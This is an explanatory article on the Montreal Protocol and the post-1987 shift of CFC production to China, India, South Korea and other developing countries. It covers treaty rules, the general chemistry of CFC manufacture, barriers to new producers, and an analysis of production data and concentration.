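# The spread of CFC production to China, India and South Korea after 1987

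## CFCs, their makers before 1987, and the rules of the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. For much of the twentieth century, industry used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam, spray cans and cleaning fluids. CFCs destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and in September 1987 twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits how much each country may make and use. At the time, a small group of American, European and Japanese companies made most of the world's supply. Over the next two decades those companies stopped making CFCs, while producers in China, India, South Korea and several other developing countries expanded and later closed.

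### Uses, and the damage to ozone

CFCs do not burn, have low toxicity and last for decades without breaking down, which suited them to an unusually wide range of uses. *Vital Ozone Graphics 2.0*, a primer from the United Nations Environment Programme, lists their use in foam for mattresses and car dashboards, in deodorant sprays, and as solvents for cleaning metal parts in electronic equipment. Halons, relatives of CFCs that contain bromine, protected offices, data centres and power stations against fire.

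The uses of CFCs differed from country to country, and so did the difficulty of cutting them. Spray cans accounted for 53 percent of the use of the two main compounds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, in the European Economic Community (EEC) in 1986, according to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and a 1988 analysis by the US Environmental Protection Agency put the aerosol share there at 5 percent, down from 56 percent in 1974. In Japan, nearly half of all CFCs went into cleaning, largely of circuit boards and other electronic parts. Europe could therefore halve its use almost entirely by giving up CFC spray cans, for which cheap replacements already existed, but American firms no longer had that option.

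The stability that made CFCs useful also lets them reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. UNEP estimates that a single chlorine atom can then destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules in a chain reaction. Bromine from halons does more damage per kilogram. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, proposed the mechanism in 1974, and in 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica.

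### The established producers

The world produced 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs in 1985, a little over a million tonnes, and American plants made about 30 percent of that (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*). The industrialized countries together made roughly 95 percent of the world's CFCs in 1986 (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015, *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*).

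The best figures for individual firms are American. US regulators gave each producer a baseline allowance that reflected its 1986 output, and the amounts are still listed in the federal code, in eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*. The allowances for the five main CFCs total about 329,000 tonnes, half of it DuPont's. *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (1986), from the environmental newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, gives an estimate of DuPont's share of the world total. Production in Europe and Japan is harder to establish. UNEP kept countries' production reports confidential, so McDonald used regional totals for CFC-11 and CFC-12 from an industry survey that left out the Soviet Union and China, along with a figure that Japan had announced for its own production.

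| Company | Home country | Share of CFC output, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | United States | 20 to 25 percent of the world; about 50 percent of the US |
| Allied-Signal (earlier Allied Chemical) | United States | about 25 percent of the US |
| ICI | United Kingdom | all EEC plants together: about 50 percent of surveyed CFC-11 and CFC-12 |
| Atochem | France | within the EEC total |
| Hoechst | West Germany | within the EEC total |
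| Asahi Glass, Daikin | Japan | all Japanese plants together: about 10 percent of surveyed CFC-11 and CFC-12 |

These figures are reasonably consistent. DuPont's American allowance alone equals about 16 percent of the 1985 world total, so the rest of its 20 to 25 percent share presumably came from abroad. An industry list from UNEP (1982) includes DuPont subsidiaries in the Netherlands, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, and a DuPont company in Canada. Because of the Dutch plant, the EEC row includes some American-owned output. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy, put the company at nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s, so its position had hardly changed in a decade. Japan's share in the table is probably too low, because the survey did not cover CFC-113, the cleaning solvent in which Japanese industry specialized.

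### What the Protocol counts

Factories emit less than 2 percent of CFCs and halons during production. Nearly all the rest escapes later, when people use, test or scrap products that contain them. According to McDonald, users were too many and too scattered to monitor, so the treaty's negotiators limited each country's production and consumption and set rules on trade.

Article 1 of the Montreal Protocol, in the current text on UNEP's website, defines production as the amount a country makes, minus the amounts it destroys by approved methods or uses up entirely as feedstock (the raw material for another chemical). Recycled material does not count. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. In 1986, for example, EEC plants made about 372,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and exported 111,000, so EEC consumption was about 260,000 tonnes before adding any imports. Because the Protocol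 limits both figures, a country cannot make unlimited amounts for export, or close its plants and import as much as it likes.

The limits apply to weighted tonnes. *Article 3*, in UNEP's text, requires a country to multiply its output of each substance by that substance's ozone depletion potential (ODP), a measure of its damage relative to CFC-11, and add up the results within each group of substances. CFC-11 and CFC-12 both have an ODP of 1, CFC-113 has 0.8 and halon-1301 has 10, so a thousand tonnes of CFC-113 count as 800 ODP tonnes. Since the ceiling covers the group total, a country can cut whichever CFC is easiest to give up. Japan, for example, could protect its supply of CFC-113, an electronics solvent, by cutting CFC-12 faster. A country cannot make up for excess CFCs by cutting halons, which form a separate group.

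The feedstock exclusion was added after 1987. The original definition of production subtracted only what a country destroyed. The exclusion exists because a molecule that a factory turns into something else never reaches the stratosphere. Carbon tetrachloride, for example, depletes ozone when people use it as a solvent, but it is also a raw material for CFCs, and the exclusion leaves that second use outside the production limits. This makes breaches harder to prove, because an inspector who finds a plant making a controlled chemical must also find out where the output went.

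### Two classes of country, two sets of dates

The protocol originally required industrialized countries to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, cut them by 20 percent from July 1993 and cut them by 50 percent from July 1998. For halons, it required only a freeze, from 1992. The parties then tightened the schedule more than once, until it required industrialized countries to end halon production at the start of 1994 and CFC production at the start of 1996. They set the CFC date in November 1992, according to *Producers of CFC alternatives gear up for 1996 phaseout*, an article in *Chemical and Engineering News*.

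Article 5 of the Protocol sets a slower schedule for developing countries whose annual consumption of the controlled substances is below 0.3 kilograms per person. EPA put CFC use in 1985 much higher in industrialized countries, at about 1.2 kilograms per person in the United States and 0.9 in both the EEC and Japan. These "Article 5 countries" could at first delay each step by ten years if they stayed under the threshold. Under the later schedule, they had until 2010 to end both CFC and halon production. A company in an Article 5 country could therefore lawfully make CFCs for fourteen years after producers in the industrialized countries had, with narrow exceptions, stopped.

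The treaty also required its members to stop buying controlled substances from non-members in 1990 and to stop selling to them in 1993. In 1990 the parties decided to create a Multilateral Fund, which pays Article 5 countries' agreed extra costs of compliance. An Executive Committee of seven members from Article 5 countries and seven from industrialized countries oversees the fund.

### Why a small number of producers seemed to help

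EPA's 1988 analysis makes the practical case for regulating producers and importers rather than users most clearly, because the agency had to choose how to carry out the treaty at home. It compared several options, including a permit auction open to anyone and quotas for producers and importers. The United States had five CFC makers, or seven companies counting halon makers, and about fourteen importers, while at least 40,000 firms used the chemicals. Under quotas, the agency could collect regular reports from about twenty companies, check them against company records and occasionally visit plants. Users would need no permits. As supply shrank, the price would rise, and each user could decide whether to pay it or switch to an alternative.

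There were also few producers to persuade, and they could act together. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, contrasts the small group of large CFC makers with the user industries, which ranged from refrigerator repair shops to electronics manufacturers and were too diverse to coordinate. Within months of the Protocol's signing, thirteen CFC producers had founded joint programmes to test the toxicity and environmental effects of possible replacements. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reported that eight of them, including Atochem and Daikin, agreed to share toxicity results on one compound, HCFC-141b.

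The companies that made CFCs were also the most likely source of substitutes. In its account of the search for less harmful compounds, CNN Money (1988) named five companies, all CFC makers: DuPont, Allied-Signal, ICI, Hoechst and Asahi Glass. DuPont alone committed over $30 million to the search in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. An expert panel that EPA organized in 1988 expected new compounds to take five to ten years to reach the market. Seidel and colleagues recount that ICI and DuPont opened the first commercial-scale plants for HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFC-12, in 1990.

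Relying on so few firms had drawbacks, some of which EPA recognized at the time. It worried that an auction among seven producers would lead to domination or collusion, and it saw that free quotas would give existing companies a valuable right. According to Falkner, governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so they depended on the producers to learn what was technically possible, and the producers' investment decisions helped set the pace of regulation.

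### Concentration by country, by firm and by plant

"A few producers" can mean a few countries, companies or factories. A treaty binds countries, so the number of producing countries determines how many governments have to agree. Companies have the research money and the ability to bring out a substitute, and factories are the sites that inspectors visit.

In 1986, 22 of the countries that reported to the Protocol had CFC plants. Nine of these were Article 5 countries, but they produced very little of the output. Production was more concentrated by firm, with DuPont alone making a fifth to a quarter of the world total. The plants were more spread out because CFCs were cheap relative to the cost of shipping them, as Maxwell and Briscoe note, so companies built near their large markets. The process was also simple enough for small plants to work.

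Concentration by country, firm and plant need not change together. By 1989 Atochem, a French company, had bought Racon, the smallest American CFC maker, and its parent company was bidding for Pennwalt, the third largest. The federal allowance list later showed Atochem's American arm with 16 percent of the US baseline, which probably combines Racon's and Pennwalt's shares. Ownership had become more concentrated, and partly French, although no plant had moved. The Protocol also allowed "industrial rationalization", in which one country transfers production rights to another so that a multinational can close an uneconomic plant and make the same amount elsewhere. Output then gathers in fewer plants while the firm's share stays the same. By the late 1990s China made more ozone-depleting substances than any other country, but much of its output came from small plants, so production was dominated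 by one country while remaining fragmented among factories.

When EPA discussed whether producers should be free to trade quotas, it judged that new companies were unlikely to enter the market, because a CFC plant required a good deal of capital and the permitted market was about to shrink. That was reasonable for the United States. In Article 5 countries, however, demand was growing and the first cuts were a decade further off, so the only obstacle to new producers was the cost and difficulty of building a plant.

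## How CFCs are made and why new producers could enter

CFC-11 and CFC-12 are carbon tetrachloride with some of its chlorine replaced by fluorine. By 1987 industry had been making them this way for more than half a century. A new producer needed two bulk chemicals, a plant that could hold a corrosive mixture under pressure, and people who could run it. Many chemical companies could meet these requirements, though they could not necessarily make CFCs as cheaply as DuPont.

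### From fluorspar to finished CFC

The fluorine comes from fluorspar, a mined mineral that is mostly calcium fluoride. Heated with sulphuric acid, it gives off hydrogen fluoride (HF) and leaves calcium sulphate behind:

CaF₂ + H₂SO₄ → 2HF + CaSO₄

Carbon tetrachloride, the other ingredient, comes from treating methane or other hydrocarbons with chlorine. When HF and carbon tetrachloride meet over an antimony catalyst, a fluorine atom takes the place of one chlorine atom and the product is CFC-11:

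CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl

If the reaction continues, a second fluorine atom goes in and CFC-11 becomes CFC-12:

CCl₃F + HF → CCl₂F₂ + HCl

CFC-12 takes twice as much hydrogen fluoride (HF) per molecule as CFC-11. The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, TEAP (2019), estimates that the raw materials for CFC-12 cost roughly one and a half times as much as those for CFC-11.

In a 1984 report on carbon tetrachloride, EPA described how a typical plant made CFCs. Pumps feed hydrogen fluoride (HF), carbon tetrachloride and some chlorine, which keeps the catalyst active, into a reactor. The reactor runs at 0 to 200°C and at up to about 34 times atmospheric pressure. Vapour rises from it into a distillation column, which returns the catalyst and any half-reacted material to the reactor. The CFCs leave the column with hydrogen chloride and leftover HF.

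The rest of the plant cleans and separates the product. One column removes the hydrogen chloride. Chilling then splits the remaining liquid into two layers, and the HF layer goes back to the reactor. Caustic soda neutralizes the last traces of acid, and sulphuric acid and alumina remove water. The last two columns draw off CFC-12, which boils at about −30°C, and then CFC-11, which boils at about 24°C. Many older plants were simpler. They washed the acid out with water, which produced contaminated hydrochloric acid, and did not recover the HF.

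Operators control the mix of products by adjusting the temperature, the pressure, the proportions of the ingredients and the state of the catalyst. According to TEAP, a plant can comfortably make anything from 30 percent CFC-11 and 70 percent CFC-12 to 70 percent CFC-11 and 30 percent CFC-12. Making only CFC-12 is fairly easy. Making only CFC-11 is harder because the operator has to stop the reaction halfway, but a cooler reactor and a less aggressive catalyst can bring the CFC-11 share above 90 percent. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) also note in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* that CFC-12 is usually, but not inevitably, a by-product of making CFC-11.

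A minority of producers in industrialized countries passed the ingredients as vapour through heated tubes packed with a solid catalyst. This method produced a wider mix of products, needed more distillation and suited CFC-12 much better than CFC-11.

### Switching to HCFC-22

With chloroform in place of carbon tetrachloride, the same kind of plant makes HCFC-22, a refrigerant that harms ozone less:

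CHCl₃ + 2HF → CHClF₂ + 2HCl

HCFC-22 is made with the same antimony catalyst as CFC-11 and CFC-12, and the reactor, columns and compressors have the same basic design. Until the CFC phase-out, some companies ran "swing plants" that alternated between HCFC-22 and the two CFCs, and TEAP calls the change straightforward in either direction. It estimates that a modern plant able to make 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year could instead make up to 50,000 tonnes of CFC-11, mostly because a CFC-11 molecule is about 1.6 times as heavy.

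Plants can switch between CFCs and HCFC-22 only within limits, because their equipment is sized for one product and a sudden change in operating conditions can damage it. Still, the option to switch made investment less risky, since a company that built a CFC plant in the late 1980s could expect to use much of the equipment for HCFC-22 once CFC controls took effect. It also makes the controls harder to verify, because a country that has closed its CFC plants but kept an HCFC-22 plant can still technically make CFCs.

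### What might have kept newcomers out

CFCs were a commodity by the 1980s. Seidel and colleagues put the price at roughly $1.50 per kilogram and describe CFCs as widely available from multiple suppliers. UNEP's 1982 industry list has twenty companies, including Union Carbide, which had stopped production in 1977. Several had affiliates in smaller markets: Hoechst in Spain and Brazil, and the French firm Ugine Kuhlmann in Spain, Australia and Venezuela. So many suppliers of an identical product could not easily keep secrets or hold prices up, but a newcomer might still have faced legal, technical or financial obstacles.

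Patents protected CFC production in its early years. According to Salem Press, General Motors and DuPont set up a joint company, Kinetic Chemicals, which began making CFC-12 in December 1930, and General Motors received a US patent in 1935. American patents then lasted seventeen years from the date of grant, so this one expired in 1952. By the early 1960s DuPont had rivals, and *The Organic Fluorochemicals Industry* listed Pennsalt, Union Carbide and the General Chemical division of what became Allied-Signal alongside it. Chemical companies were still patenting new production routes in the 1980s, but a newcomer could use the old one. *Examining Patents for Alternatives to Hydrofluorocarbons in India* (Chaturvedi, Deol and colleagues, 2016) reviewed earlier transitions under the Montreal Protocol and found that patents had not stopped developing countries from expanding production. One example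 was the Indian company SRF, which started making CFCs and HCFCs in 1989.

Know-how was a more serious obstacle, although the method was not secret. The catalogue of IHS Markit (1973) lists a report on producing CFC-11, CFC-12 and HCFC-22 by the standard liquid process, published fourteen years before the Protocol. TEAP explains that many combinations of temperature, pressure and catalyst work about equally well, so a new operator did not have to find one exact set of conditions.

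Running the plant reliably was harder. Mild steel normally holds the reaction mixture safely, but when conditions change, the mixture can, somewhat unpredictably, corrode through thick metal within hours. The Soviet Union had some kind of trouble with two new plants at Volgograd and Yavan, opened in 1980 and 1983. According to a trade survey cited by TEAP, they had a capacity of 30,000 tonnes a year but were running at a quarter of it in 1984. The Soviet Union had a large chemical industry and had been making CFCs since the 1960s, but this did not guarantee a smooth start.

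Hydrogen fluoride adds to the difficulty, though it was more of a barrier to safe production than to production itself. It burns skin and lungs, and its vapour can spread from a leak, so a careful operator needs sealed equipment, good instruments and trained staff. These costs are a greater burden for small plants, but an owner can avoid some of them by accepting more danger and leakage. TEAP estimates that the tightest, most automated plants lose as little as 0.05 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals they handle, while small batch plants can lose up to 5 percent.

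Most countries with a chemical industry could get the raw materials. At perfect yield, a tonne of CFC-12 takes about 0.65 tonnes of pure fluorspar, a mineral that is traded internationally, and 1.3 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. Of the five American CFC makers, only DuPont also appears on EPA's list of major carbon tetrachloride makers, so the other four presumably bought theirs. Racon, for example, had its plant in Wichita, where Vulcan Materials made carbon tetrachloride. Making chloroform also unavoidably produces some carbon tetrachloride.

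Carbon tetrachloride, the feedstock for CFC-11 and CFC-12, could still run short. About 81 percent of the American supply went into these two CFCs in 1981, so its makers had little reason to keep plants open once CFC output began to fall. After several plants closed in 1991, American output of carbon tetrachloride dropped from 400 million to 250 million pounds, and *Supplies tight for CFC-11 and -12* (1992) describes shortages that disrupted CFC producers in the first half of 1992. Carbon tetrachloride makers in countries where CFC demand was rising had a growing market instead. Seidel and colleagues list cheap feedstocks first among the reasons for China's rapid expansion, followed by low energy prices and chemical expertise.

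The cost of a Chinese plant for HFC-134a, which is harder to make than CFCs, gives a rough ceiling for the cost of a CFC plant. China used $17 million of its money from the Multilateral Fund to finance a factory with a capacity of 5,000 tonnes a year, or $3,400 per tonne of annual capacity. A CFC plant has fewer stages and should cost less, although the $17 million may not have covered the whole Chinese project. At $1.50 per kilogram, 5,000 tonnes of CFCs would have brought in $7.5 million a year, so even at $17 million the plant would have cost a little over two years' sales. A large company or state enterprise could raise that much if it expected a decade or more of demand, as producers in Article 5 countries could.

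### Why HFC-134a was harder

HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFC-12, has two carbon atoms and four fluorine atoms, and no chlorine. One common route starts from trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, and needs two separate reactions:

C₂HCl₃ + 3HF → CF₃CH₂Cl + 2HCl

CF₃CH₂Cl + HF → CF₃CH₂F + HCl

The second reaction runs backwards easily, so only part of the material converts on each pass and the plant has to separate and recycle the rest. Another route starts from CFC-113, rearranges the molecule, adds fluorine and then replaces the remaining chlorine with hydrogen. The amounts of HF below are calculated from the chemical equations and assume no waste.

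| Product | Starting material | Reaction stages | HF per tonne of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | carbon tetrachloride | one | 0.15 tonnes |
| CFC-12 | carbon tetrachloride | two fluorine swaps in one reactor | 0.33 tonnes |
| HCFC-22 | chloroform | two fluorine swaps in one reactor | 0.46 tonnes |
| HFC-134a | trichloroethylene | two reactions under different conditions | 0.78 tonnes |

In 1987 HFC-134a existed only in laboratory quantities, and nobody could be sure it was safe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* (1988), DuPont and Allied-Signal expected at least five years of tests before they could sell their substitutes for CFC-11 and CFC-12. DuPont had recently abandoned a promising solvent partway through a two-year trial, after it proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

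Producers expected the new compound to be expensive. Seidel and colleagues report that DuPont and EPA forecast a price three to five times that of CFCs, while ICI forecast six to eight times. With CFCs at $1.50 per kilogram, the forecasts ranged from $4.50 to $12, which turned out to be too high. No refrigerator maker would pay such a premium while CFC-12 was still freely on sale. An expert panel that EPA convened in 1988 named the lack of global controls on CFCs as the biggest barrier to commercializing the alternatives.

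A few multinationals also held the early patents on making HFCs. Many of these patents dated from the years just after Molina and Rowland's warning and were expiring by the time Article 5 countries faced their first cuts. The patent on HFC-134a itself had expired by 2005, according to Chaturvedi and colleagues. In the 1990s, a company in an Article 5 country needed a licence or its own process to make HFC-134a.

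Chaturvedi and colleagues show that industrialized countries made almost all the world's HCFCs until 1995, even though HCFC-22 was no harder to make than CFC-12. On technical grounds, production of CFCs and HCFC-22 should have spread to new countries well before production of HFC-134a. New producers were able to make HCFC-22 before they made it in large quantities, which suggests that demand and the Protocol's timetable mattered as much as the chemistry.

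### Easy to start, harder to compete

There is good evidence that CFC production was technically easy, since several Article 5 countries already had plants before the Protocol. The evidence about costs is much weaker, but most of it suggests that small plants were not competitive.

In theory, large plants had a clear advantage. EPA recorded one American plant producing 7.6 tonnes of CFCs an hour, which would be about 60,000 tonnes in a year of 8,000 working hours. Chemical engineers commonly assume that the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. By that rule, a plant a tenth of the size costs about a quarter as much to build, or about two and a half times as much per tonne of capacity. Equipment to recover HF and turn hydrogen chloride into a saleable product is also easier to justify at a large plant. However, the industrialized countries' dominance of CFC production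 in 1986 is weak evidence that their costs were lower, because most of the customers were there too.

Small plants could also survive because shipping costs partly protected them from distant rivals, and because their owners could save money on safety, pollution control and purity. When TEAP investigated illegal CFC-11, it considered an extreme case, a tiny plant that would work in batches with minimal equipment, make a low-grade product fit for blowing foam, and perhaps leak a tenth of its output. After the industrialized countries had closed most of their plants, a small producer in an Article 5 country had to match its neighbours' costs but no longer DuPont's.

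## How far production moved between 1986 and 2010

Industrialized countries made about 95 percent of the world's CFCs in 1986, but by 1999 the Article 5 countries made about two-thirds. Production in the Article 5 countries had only roughly doubled, while production in the industrialized countries had fallen by 95 percent, so most of the change in shares came from plants closing there.

### Production by country

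The Ozone Secretariat, a UNEP office, collects the production figures that governments must submit each year under the Protocol. Most of the table below comes from UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on Information Provided by the Parties* (2001). Amounts are in ODP tonnes of CFCs, rounded to the nearest hundred, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | World | Industrialized | Article 5 | China | India | South Korea | Russia |
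|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1,060,600 | 1,016,200 | 44,300 | 15,100 for China, India and South Korea together | (with China) | (with China) | 105,300 |
| 1995–97, yearly average | – | – | 108,500 | 47,000 | 22,600 | – | – |
| 1998 | 146,900 | 46,100 | 100,800 | – | – | – | about 13,800 |
| 1999 | 147,200 | 50,000 | 97,300 | 44,700 | 22,500 | about 7,200 | 18,400 |
| 2005 | 40,000 to 50,000 (rough estimate) | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

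Separate 1986 figures for China, India and South Korea are missing, but a regional total gives their approximate combined output. Four Asian producers made 135,145 tonnes that year. Japan made 119,998 of those, which leaves about 15,100 for China, India and one of the two Koreas. A similar subtraction for 1999 leaves about 7,200 tonnes for the Korean producer, which was almost certainly South Korea because its chemical industry was much larger than the North's.

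The estimate for 2005 is less secure. *Current Trends, Mixing Ratios, and Emissions of Ozone-Depleting Substances and Their Substitutes* (Montzka, Daniel and colleagues, 2008), a draft chapter of a US government review, puts world production of all ozone-depleting substances in 2005 at 95 percent below its late-1980s peak, with CFCs making up half of what remained. UNEP's starting figures for all these substances add up to about 1.9 million ODP tonnes. If the peak was near that level, production in 2005 was about 95,000 ODP tonnes, of which a little under 50,000 were CFCs.

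The table has no rows for 1990, 2000 or 2010. Consumption figures partly fill the 1990 gap, as the next part explains. Output in 2010 should have been close to zero, since the Article 5 countries' phase-out deadline fell that year.

### A larger share of a much smaller total

A country's share of world output can rise steeply without much new production. If industrialized countries cut their output from 95 units to 5 while developing countries raise theirs from 5 to 10, the developing countries' share goes from 5 percent to 67 percent, although their output only doubles. Even if their output stayed at 5 units, their share would reach 50 percent.

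Between 1986 and 1999, CFC production in the industrialized countries fell from 96% to just under 5% of the 1986 world total, while production in the Article 5 countries rose from 4% to 9% of that total. The industrialized countries cut about 18 tonnes of production for every tonne the Article 5 countries added.

Two calculations help separate growth from closures. The first keeps a group's output at its 1986 level while everyone else's changes as it actually did. The second does the reverse.

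| | All Article 5 countries | China, India and South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share, 1986 | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Actual share, 1999 | 66.0% | 50.6% |
| Share in 1999 with no change in own output | 47.0% | 17.2% |
| Share in 1999 with no change in anyone else's output | 8.7% | 6.7% |

When closures elsewhere shrink the world total, each extra tonne a group produces adds more to its share. The portion of the increase attributed to growth therefore depends on whether the calculation applies growth or closures first. Averaging the results of the two orders attributes about a fifth of the rise in the Article 5 countries' share to their own growth and four-fifths to cuts elsewhere.

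Growth in output explains about two-fifths of the gain for China, India and South Korea. Their combined output rose almost fivefold, from 15,100 to 74,500 tonnes. Over the same period, output in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela fell from 29,200 to 22,800 tonnes. Those four countries made about two-thirds of the recorded Article 5 output in 1986, so production moved within the developing world as well as towards it. The 59,000 tonnes added by the three Asian countries equalled only 6 percent of the fall in industrialized countries' output.

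The same pattern had begun by 1990, at least in consumption. UNEP's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* (1992) reports that industrialized countries cut their CFC use from 971,342 to 636,588 tonnes between 1986 and 1990, while developing countries other than China and India raised theirs from 18,791 to 26,193 tonnes. This 39 percent increase offset only about 2 percent of the industrialized countries' cut, but the developing countries' share of the two groups' combined use doubled from about 2 to 4 percent.

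### China's 34 percent

China had been the largest producer of ozone-depleting substances since 1996, and in 1997 it made 34 percent of the world total, according to Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. They took the 34 percent figure, which covers all ozone-depleting substances and not only CFCs, from a compilation by Sebastian Oberthür, a researcher on environmental agreements.

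In 1999 China made about 30 percent of the world's CFCs, 90 percent of its halons and 11 percent of its HCFCs, measured in ODP tonnes. Its share of all controlled substances that year was 27 percent. Halons add heavily to that total because they have high ODPs, and China's halon output had fallen from an average of 41,000 ODP tonnes in 1995–97 to 22,700 in 1999. This probably helps to explain why China's overall share was higher in 1997.

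Zhao and Ortolano give two reasons for the rise in China's share. The phase-out in industrialized countries shrank the world total. Chinese demand, especially for household refrigerators, foam and fire protection, also grew with the economy. Their explanation fits the calculation above, in which closures mattered more but growth was also substantial.

### Russia's late closure

Russia is the main exception to the industrialized countries' rapid exit. It made 105,300 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, about a tenth of the world total, and still made 18,400 tonnes in 1999, more than three years after the general deadline. The Protocol's members had negotiated a later timetable with Russia, and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, was supporting the phase-out. Russia's production and consumption in 1999 still exceeded the limits in that timetable.

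Russian production had also risen by about a third since 1998. The industrialized countries' total output rose by 8 percent in 1999, but would have fallen slightly without Russia.

Russia then told the Secretariat that all production of CFCs, halons and several other controlled substances had stopped as of 20 December 2000. The World Bank, which was managing the project, later confirmed this to the committee that monitors compliance. If every other country had kept its output at the 1999 level, Russia's closure would have raised the Article 5 share from 66 to about 75 percent.

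### How concentrated production was

The Herfindahl index measures how far a few producers dominate a market. To calculate it by country, one squares each country's share of world output and adds up the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H equals 1 if one country makes everything and 0.1 if ten countries make equal amounts. Squaring the market shares gives the largest producers most of the weight, so a country with 30 percent of the market adds 0.09 and a country with 3 percent adds 0.0009.

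| Rank | 1986 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, 29.3% | China, 30.4% |
| 2 | Germany, 11.7% | India, 15.3% |
| 3 | Japan, 11.3% | Russia, 12.5% |
| 4 | Russia, 9.9% | Netherlands, 10.7% |
| 5 | United Kingdom, 9.6% | Brazil, 7.7% |
| Herfindahl index, all countries | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Some of the smaller producers appear only in combined figures, but dividing these in different ways changes the index by less than 0.002. Seven equal producers would give an index of 0.14, and a little over six would give 0.16. Production was therefore about as concentrated by country in 1999 as in 1986, although the leading countries were almost entirely different. China had taken the place of the United States, whose output had fallen from 311,000 tonnes to 436 tonnes. Removing Russia from the 1999 figures raises the index to about 0.185, which is probably a better guide to concentration after Russia's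 plants closed.

This result depends on treating each European country separately. Seven members of the European Community made CFCs in 1986, and together they accounted for 42 percent of world output. If they are counted as one producer, the index falls from 0.28 in 1986 to 0.19 in 1999. Separate counting is suitable for studying which governments had to enforce production limits, but the combined figure may be more useful for studying how many parties had to agree, since the Community negotiated as a bloc.

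Neither version measures concentration among companies. An index by company for 1986 would count DuPont's plants in several countries together, and they would add between 0.04 and 0.06. China's 30 percent share adds 0.092 to the country index for 1999, but ten independent companies sharing that output equally would have added a total of only 0.009 to a company index. Much of China's output came from small plants, so concentration by company probably fell even though concentration by country barely changed.

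An index by plant would need each factory's output, which national totals do not include. Two countries with equal production can have very different numbers of sites to inspect.

### How reliable the figures are

The broad shift in production is so large that even considerable errors in the data would not change the overall picture. The exact growth of Article 5 production is less certain, partly because several of the main producers joined the treaty late, including China in 1991 and India soon afterwards. When the Secretariat compiled UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991), it had incomplete figures for India and South Korea and was using its own estimate of Chinese consumption. Countries outside the treaty had reported only 5,256 tonnes of production for 1986, for CFCs and halons combined. In later figures, CFC production in China, India and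 South Korea alone is about three times as high.

South Africa also affects the comparison. The 1991 report treated it as a developed country, and its consumption and trade figures imply that it made about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986. By 2001 it was in the Article 5 group, but UNEP's comparison of 1986 and 1999 left it out. Including it raises the group's 1986 output to about 54,500 tonnes and its share to 5 percent. On that basis, Article 5 production grew by a little under 80 percent from 1986 to 1999, rather than the 119 percent UNEP reported.

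In 1991 the Secretariat had complete Soviet data only for 1990, and it entered them under 1986 while it waited for clarification. If Russia's later figure for 1986 derives from those data, it is actually a figure for 1990. It may also omit part of Soviet production, because one of the newer Soviet plants, at Yavan, was in Tajikistan, which had still not reported any data for 1986 by August 2001.

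The earlier and later figures nevertheless agree closely on the 1986 total. The 1991 report lists metric tonnes of each CFC, which convert to about 1,066,000 ODP tonnes for the countries then in the treaty. The later figures imply a total within about 1 percent of that for the same countries. The 1991 report's printed CFC total can't be used for this check because it mistakenly includes halons.

Late reporting can also leave a producer off the list. By 19 October 2005, nearly three weeks after the deadline, South Korea and Russia had not submitted all their data for 2004. UNEP's *Information provided by the Parties in accordance with Article 7* (2005) therefore omits South Korea from its list of producers for that year. Anyone using the list to track where plants were operating could wrongly conclude that South Korea's had closed.

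Countries also subtract CFCs that were destroyed or used as feedstock from the production they report. As a result, five European countries without CFC plants reported negative production in 1999, which together lowered the world total by only 153 tonnes. Feedstock use could have a larger effect, because the figures would exclude, for example, CFC-113 that a company turned into HFC-134a.

The data come from governments, so their accuracy depends on what companies tell officials and what officials pass on. Trade figures give some idea of the errors. Reported CFC exports in 1999 were 30 percent higher than reported imports, although the two should match. Missing reports probably explain part of the gap, since 19 Article 5 countries had sent no data for that year.

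Atmospheric measurements provide a check that does not rely on governments. Using air samples, Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions of ozone-depleting substances and their substitutes had fallen by 77 to 82 percent from their peak by 2005. Emissions should fall more slowly than production because old equipment and foam keep leaking for years. The measurements therefore support the reported decline, but this leakage makes modest unreported production hard to detect, and global averages cannot show which country is responsible.

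### Western plants that kept producing

Even accurate production figures would not fully show who used CFCs. The Protocol allowed producers in industrialized countries to exceed their limits to supply Article 5 countries, originally by up to 10 percent of their 1986 output. The combined allowance was about 100,000 tonnes a year, slightly more than the Article 5 countries made in 1999.

Western companies used only part of this allowance, but in 1999 plants in Western Europe and the United States still made 31,600 tonnes, or 21 percent of the world total. The Netherlands made half of this and reported that 68 percent of its output was for Article 5 countries. All of Greece's output and much of Spain's and Italy's was also for these countries. Some of the rest went to essential uses that the Protocol's members had approved.

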